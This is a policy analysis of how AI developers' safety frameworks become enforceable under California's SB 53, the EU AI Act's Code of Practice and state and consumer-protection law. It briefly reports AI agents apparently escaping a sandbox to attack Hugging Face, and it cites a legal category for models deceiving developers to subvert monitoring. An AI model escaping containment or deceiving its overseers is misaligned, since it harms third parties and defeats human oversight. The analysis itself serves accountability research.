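METR questioned Anthropic's judgement about the early warning threshold in its review of the August Risk Report, which shows that an outside reader with access to the evidence can publicly contest a company's interpretation. But METR's review came out 83 days after the report was published and 113 days after the date to which the report applied, and a review that late can influence the company's next decision more easily than the one under review.

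The roughly annual review of Anthropic's compliance covers only procedure, so it does little to help settle a dispute over whether a model was "significantly more capable". Anthropic's public log of its policy, up to version 3.3, contains no result from an outside procedural review. Its only account of compliance is the company's own review from 2024.

### What independent scores measure

Scores for the policies are mostly based on their texts. The grades in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for example, can show that a policy leaves key terms undefined, which makes disputes more likely, but they cannot settle who was right about GPT-5.3-Codex because that depends on what OpenAI did internally.

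The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. It credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework, commitments to third-party audits and solid tests for misalignment, and OpenAI with strong external testing. It also recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. The xAI case suggests that quantitative thresholds would narrow the disputes but not end them unless the policy also defines which models the thresholds apply to.

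There is much less evidence on adherence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that external assessments of compliance were still limited, as Gallagher notes. She argues that auditors alone would not solve the problem, since a company can deliberately write an easy standard and then pass an audit against it. Her model is financial accounting in the United States, where an expert non-profit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has defended letting developers decide the content of their safety frameworks, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. His objection is about who should write the rules. A company could write its own and still let an outside panel decide, before a release, what they require.

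## When the law makes a policy enforceable

Since 1 January 2026, a California court has been able to rule on a developer's policy after a release, though no outside panel rules on one beforehand. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The European Union goes further and prescribes part of what a framework must contain. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document to satisfy these laws, so regulators may be unable to enforce many of the promises in their better-known policies.

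### California's SB 53

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

SB 53 requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of internal use. The law does not set the thresholds or a testing schedule. A developer must therefore test every released model each quarter if its framework promises that, but it could hardly violate a framework that states only that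 it "may" test from time to time.

SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, a duty that Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) overlooks when it objects that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". The objection does fairly describe what the law achieves when a framework makes few firm promises.

The statute also sets some deadlines of its own for large developers:

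- **Release.** Before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer publishes a transparency report. This summarises the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results and the part outside evaluators played. A system card can serve as the report.
- **Internal use.** Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.
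- **Incidents.** The developer reports a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Changes to the framework.** The developer publishes any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

In SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A public preview therefore counts as deployment, but use by a company's own staff and access for outside testers do not. If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and the model had exceeded the compute threshold, Google would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments on the day of release rather than 22 days later. Under the same law, OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model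 would have mattered less than the number of operations used to train it.

However, the report only has to summarise assessments the developer made under its own framework. If the framework required no new assessment of a model, the developer could lawfully publish a report with very little in it.

Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty. The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so a court would have to decide whether a developer that released ten models without a promised test had committed one violation or ten.

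SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a developer's management of that risk, and its compliance with its framework. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but this defence does not apply to the duty to comply with the framework. A company that sincerely misreads its own framework may therefore escape liability for saying that it complied and still owe a penalty for not complying. This matters for disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI relied on its intended meaning of an unclear clause.

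#### Finding out about a breach

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. An early draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but an amendment removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

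The whistleblower rules partly compensate for this. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that it has violated the law and tells the attorney general. Large developers must also give such employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. But these rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices that nobody retested a model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

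Incident reports will not reveal many missed tests either, because the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The statute sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably have to fit the fourth category to qualify.

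OpenAI has since asked California to close part of this gap. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require frontier models to be monitored during training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the current law as focused on obligations at deployment, but the agents involved in the attack had not been deployed.

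### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets out the basic duties in legislation and leaves the detail to a code. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can show that it meets these duties by following the July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that declines, as Meta did, must show compliance another way.

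The Code's safety chapter comes much closer than SB 53 to setting a timetable. A signatory completes a full risk assessment before it places a model on the EU market, and runs lighter evaluations throughout the model's life at trigger points that it defines in its framework. The Code's examples of triggers include elapsed time, training compute, stages of development and the tools a model can use. Anthropic dropped the first two from its own policy in February 2026. Safeguards must also be "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle", according to a clause quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

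After release, a signatory must reassess a model and update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. New tools, more computation per answer, a serious incident or better evaluation methods can undermine that case. When the developer makes the change, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, subject to the exceptions that OpenAI repeats in its framework.

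The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The fines are for breaches of the Act, so a signatory that misses a step in the Code does not automatically break the law, but it can no longer use adherence to the Code as the simplest way to prove compliance.

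The European rules also leave gaps. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and their test results are the most likely to be out of date. The Act's duties also centre on models placed on the EU market, so they are harder to apply to a model that its developer never releases.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028, which could provide the verification that California's law lacks. Auditors who can read a company's test records don't need to wait for a whistleblower, but they will seldom find a breach if the framework's promises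 are vague.

These laws are milder than some earlier bills. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the American states up to June 2026. The most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law, and these mostly require companies to keep doing what they already say they do.

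A federal law could also override the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state legislation on AI safety. The "super intelligence" accord that he and six technology executives signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no enforceable duties to replace those in the state laws.

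### Consumer-protection law and the case against OpenAI

Older laws against unfair and deceptive business practices can apply to a safety promise in any document, including a blog post. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal version. On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC would have to show that a company's statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. For a first offence, it usually obtains an order, and fines follow if the company breaks it.

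California has gone further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month and sued the company on 16 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The complaint alleges a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped.

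The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. The company replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

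Accounts of the suit in the Associated Press, The Vanguard USA and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) do not report a claim under SB 53. One possible reason is that SB 53 provides for a limited penalty, while Bonta is asking for an order that would change how OpenAI works. Another is that SB 53 would require him to identify a promise in OpenAI's framework that the company had broken.

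OpenAI may have made such a promise in the document it uses to comply with SB 53, published about six weeks before the attack. It wrote that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", where egress means outgoing network connections. Bonta could argue that OpenAI did not do this, because hundreds of agents reached the internet. OpenAI could answer that it did have a sandbox, that the agents found a way out, and that describing a control does not guarantee it will hold. The sentence also appears in a list of measures against insider threats, so it is less clearly a promise about containing models during tests.

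Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state doesn't need to make this kind of argument, because a practice can be unfair even if the company never promised to avoid it. But the state has to persuade a judge that OpenAI's testing was unreasonable or its public assurances misleading, which is a broader question than whether someone ran a test by a certain date.

The investigation also shows how hard it is to obtain evidence. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the complaint is accurate, even an authority with subpoena power had to sue for the internal records that would show what OpenAI tested and when.

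By early December 2026, no penalties under SB 53 or fines on developers under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models appear to have become public.

### Which text the law reaches

OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework, and not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. The two overlap, but OpenAI reserves the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Both promise automated tests before release for the models they cover, but their clauses on timing differ at the other stages:

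| Stage | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Halt further development at the Critical level until a Critical standard exists | Risk assessment "may take place" during development |
| Internal use | Automated tests before staff use an agent that substantially advances the frontier | Covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks from evading oversight |
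| Release | Automated tests of covered models | Automated tests of models within the framework's scope |
| After release | New tests if a significant change means the old reports no longer reasonably apply | For models under the EU AI Act, a new assessment if the case for accepting the risk is materially undermined; other checks optional |

The promise to halt training is the most important one missing from the legal document. The highest tier for cyber capability in the Frontier Governance Framework describes almost exactly the same abilities as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework bars deployment of a model at that tier while its remaining risk is unacceptable, but does not explicitly require OpenAI to stop developing it. Under the framework, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if its remaining risk is acceptable.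 A strict reader could infer that development must stop if the risk is not acceptable, but OpenAI would surely reply that it did not promise this.

SB 53 may also apply to the Preparedness Framework to some extent. The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Preparedness Framework fits that definition too. The Frontier Governance Framework also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. But the statute requires "a" framework, and OpenAI has publicly said that the Frontier Governance Framework is the one it means. I would be surprised if a court ignored that choice without some sign that OpenAI had used it to mislead people.

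The rule against misleading statements is a more reliable basis for enforcement, since it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI announced that it had followed the Preparedness Framework when it had not, the announcement could itself violate SB 53.

For the EU, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is only the public summary of a fuller document, so the European Commission may be able to hold the company to details that outsiders cannot read.

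Anthropic separated its legal compliance framework from its voluntary policy earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework to 19 December 2025 and calls it the first such plan from a major developer. Anthropic said then that it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Version 3.4 of the policy keeps this division and leaves any legal duties that exceed or differ from the policy to separate documents.

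The two Anthropic documents also cover different dangers. According to Anthropic (2026), by July 2026 the compliance framework covered cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both documents address chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by AI systems. The policy has a threshold for automated research, but the company's list of risks for the compliance framework doesn't include it. SB 53 doesn't clearly require the framework to address that risk, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes weapons, autonomous crimes and loss of control but not a rapid acceleration of research.

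Anthropic's main promises about timing are in the voluntary document. They include the schedule for Risk Reports, the 30-day clause on internal models and the conditional promises to delay in Appendix A. Unless the compliance framework repeats them, Anthropic could break any of these promises and still comply with its framework under SB 53, although it could not lawfully mislead the public about doing so.

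SB 53 is stricter than Anthropic's policy about when a developer must publish. It requires a transparency report by the day of release for any new frontier model, however modest the improvement, whereas version 3.4 of the policy lets Anthropic release a model that is not significantly more capable without publishing anything about its risks until a later Risk Report.

### A model that nobody tests again

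Suppose a developer tests a frontier model, publishes the results and releases it in the United States and the EU on 1 March 2027. On 1 June it gives the model a web browser and a command line. By autumn, customers have written much better software for running it as an agent. The weights stay the same, and the developer does not test the model again. In December, a researcher shows that the model can carry out a cyberattack that it could not manage in the original tests.

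In California, the developer has broken its duty to comply with its framework only if the framework promised a new test. A clause like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers significant changes in deployment conditions, would probably have required a test before 1 June, while a clause under which the developer "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations would not. The developer would owe a new transparency report only for a "substantially modified" model, and SB 53 lets it describe in its framework how it decides whether a model meets that threshold. It could say that adding a browser changes the product but not the model.

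The attorney general would need the version of the framework in force on 1 June, the records showing when the tools became available, and the dated test logs. The researcher's demonstration would show that the model was dangerous but would not prove a violation. A safety employee's email warning that the old results no longer applied would be more useful, particularly if the company had kept telling customers that the results were current.

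In the EU, a signatory to the Code would probably have broken its commitments on 1 June. Because the developer itself added the new tools, it had to finish a new assessment before offering them if they materially undermined its case for accepting the risk. For one of its most capable models, an updated report would also have been due by 1 September unless an exception applied. Customers' improvements are a harder case, because the duty depends on whether the developer had reasonable grounds to believe that its old assessment no longer held, which its records from monitoring the model after release would help to show. The Commission could also run its own tests of the model with the new tools, so a demonstration like the researcher's would be much stronger evidence in Europe than in California.

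| Law | Has the developer broken a duty? | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if its framework promised a new test, or it made misleading statements | Framework in force at the time, release records, dated test logs |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, for the tools it added; less clearly, for customers' software | Model Report, monitoring records, the Commission's own tests |
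| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly if it broke its own framework, as in California | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Depends on the framework; audits from 2028 could reveal a missed test | The auditor's comparison of test records with the framework |
| Consumer-protection law | If it claimed to test continuously, or if its conduct was unfair in itself | Public statements set against internal records |

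A company that had never said anything about testing after release would be in the strongest position under the American laws. The FTC would have no false claim to cite under consumer-protection law, although a state could still try to show that leaving a powerful agent untested was an unfair practice.

### Whether enforcement makes promises looser or more credible

That result supports the complaint that enforcement rewards vague drafting. Under SB 53, a developer with a firm timetable takes on a legal risk that a competitor with a loose one avoids. Company lawyers are likely to notice this, and at OpenAI the legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework.

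That framework's wording fits the complaint. The European Code requires regular updates, and OpenAI writes that it "will in any event determine" every six months whether to update its reports. No law fixes a date for lighter evaluations, and OpenAI writes only that it "may from time to time" run them. But OpenAI had been using qualified language since 2023, long before SB 53, so enforcement can't fully explain the wording.

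In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic dropped its broad promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, 54 days after SB 53 took effect. The law may have had less to do with the change than the timing suggests, because Anthropic had already moved its legal commitments to another document and gave competition as its main reason. The pressure Karnofsky described to avoid declaring a threshold crossed also exists without any law, though a legal penalty would add to it. GovAI concluded that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow.

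Anthropic has argued that the law makes developers' commitments more credible. When it endorsed SB 53, it listed among the law's merits that developers would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. It later wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies. Anthropic's rewrite of its own responsible scaling policy qualifies that claim, since the promise it abandoned was in a document it had kept voluntary. Anthropic explained the change publicly, but SB 53 did not require it to.

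The argument is stronger for promises that remain in the enforceable document. A developer that relaxes one must publish and justify the change within 30 days. If it breaks one and claims to have complied, the claim is false. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argued that a ban on lying about compliance would trigger existing whistleblower protections and focus enforcement on deliberate misconduct. Precise promises help because employees can more easily tell when the company has broken them.

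A frontier developer could treat the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation as a minor expense, so the fine alone probably gives it little reason to weaken a promise it wants to make or to keep one that has become burdensome. Lawsuits with broader remedies, such as California's case against OpenAI, may have more influence on how companies word their policies. They could also make companies cautious about what they say in blog posts and system cards, where much of the public information about testing now appears.

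A legislature can reduce the incentive to draft loosely by setting the minimum timetable itself. OpenAI cannot remove the European Code's six-month review by softening the wording of its own policy, and competitors that sign the Code accept the same duty. The review may also be enforceable in California, because OpenAI included it in the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. If the company skipped the review for a model it sells in Europe, California's attorney general could argue that it had broken California law.
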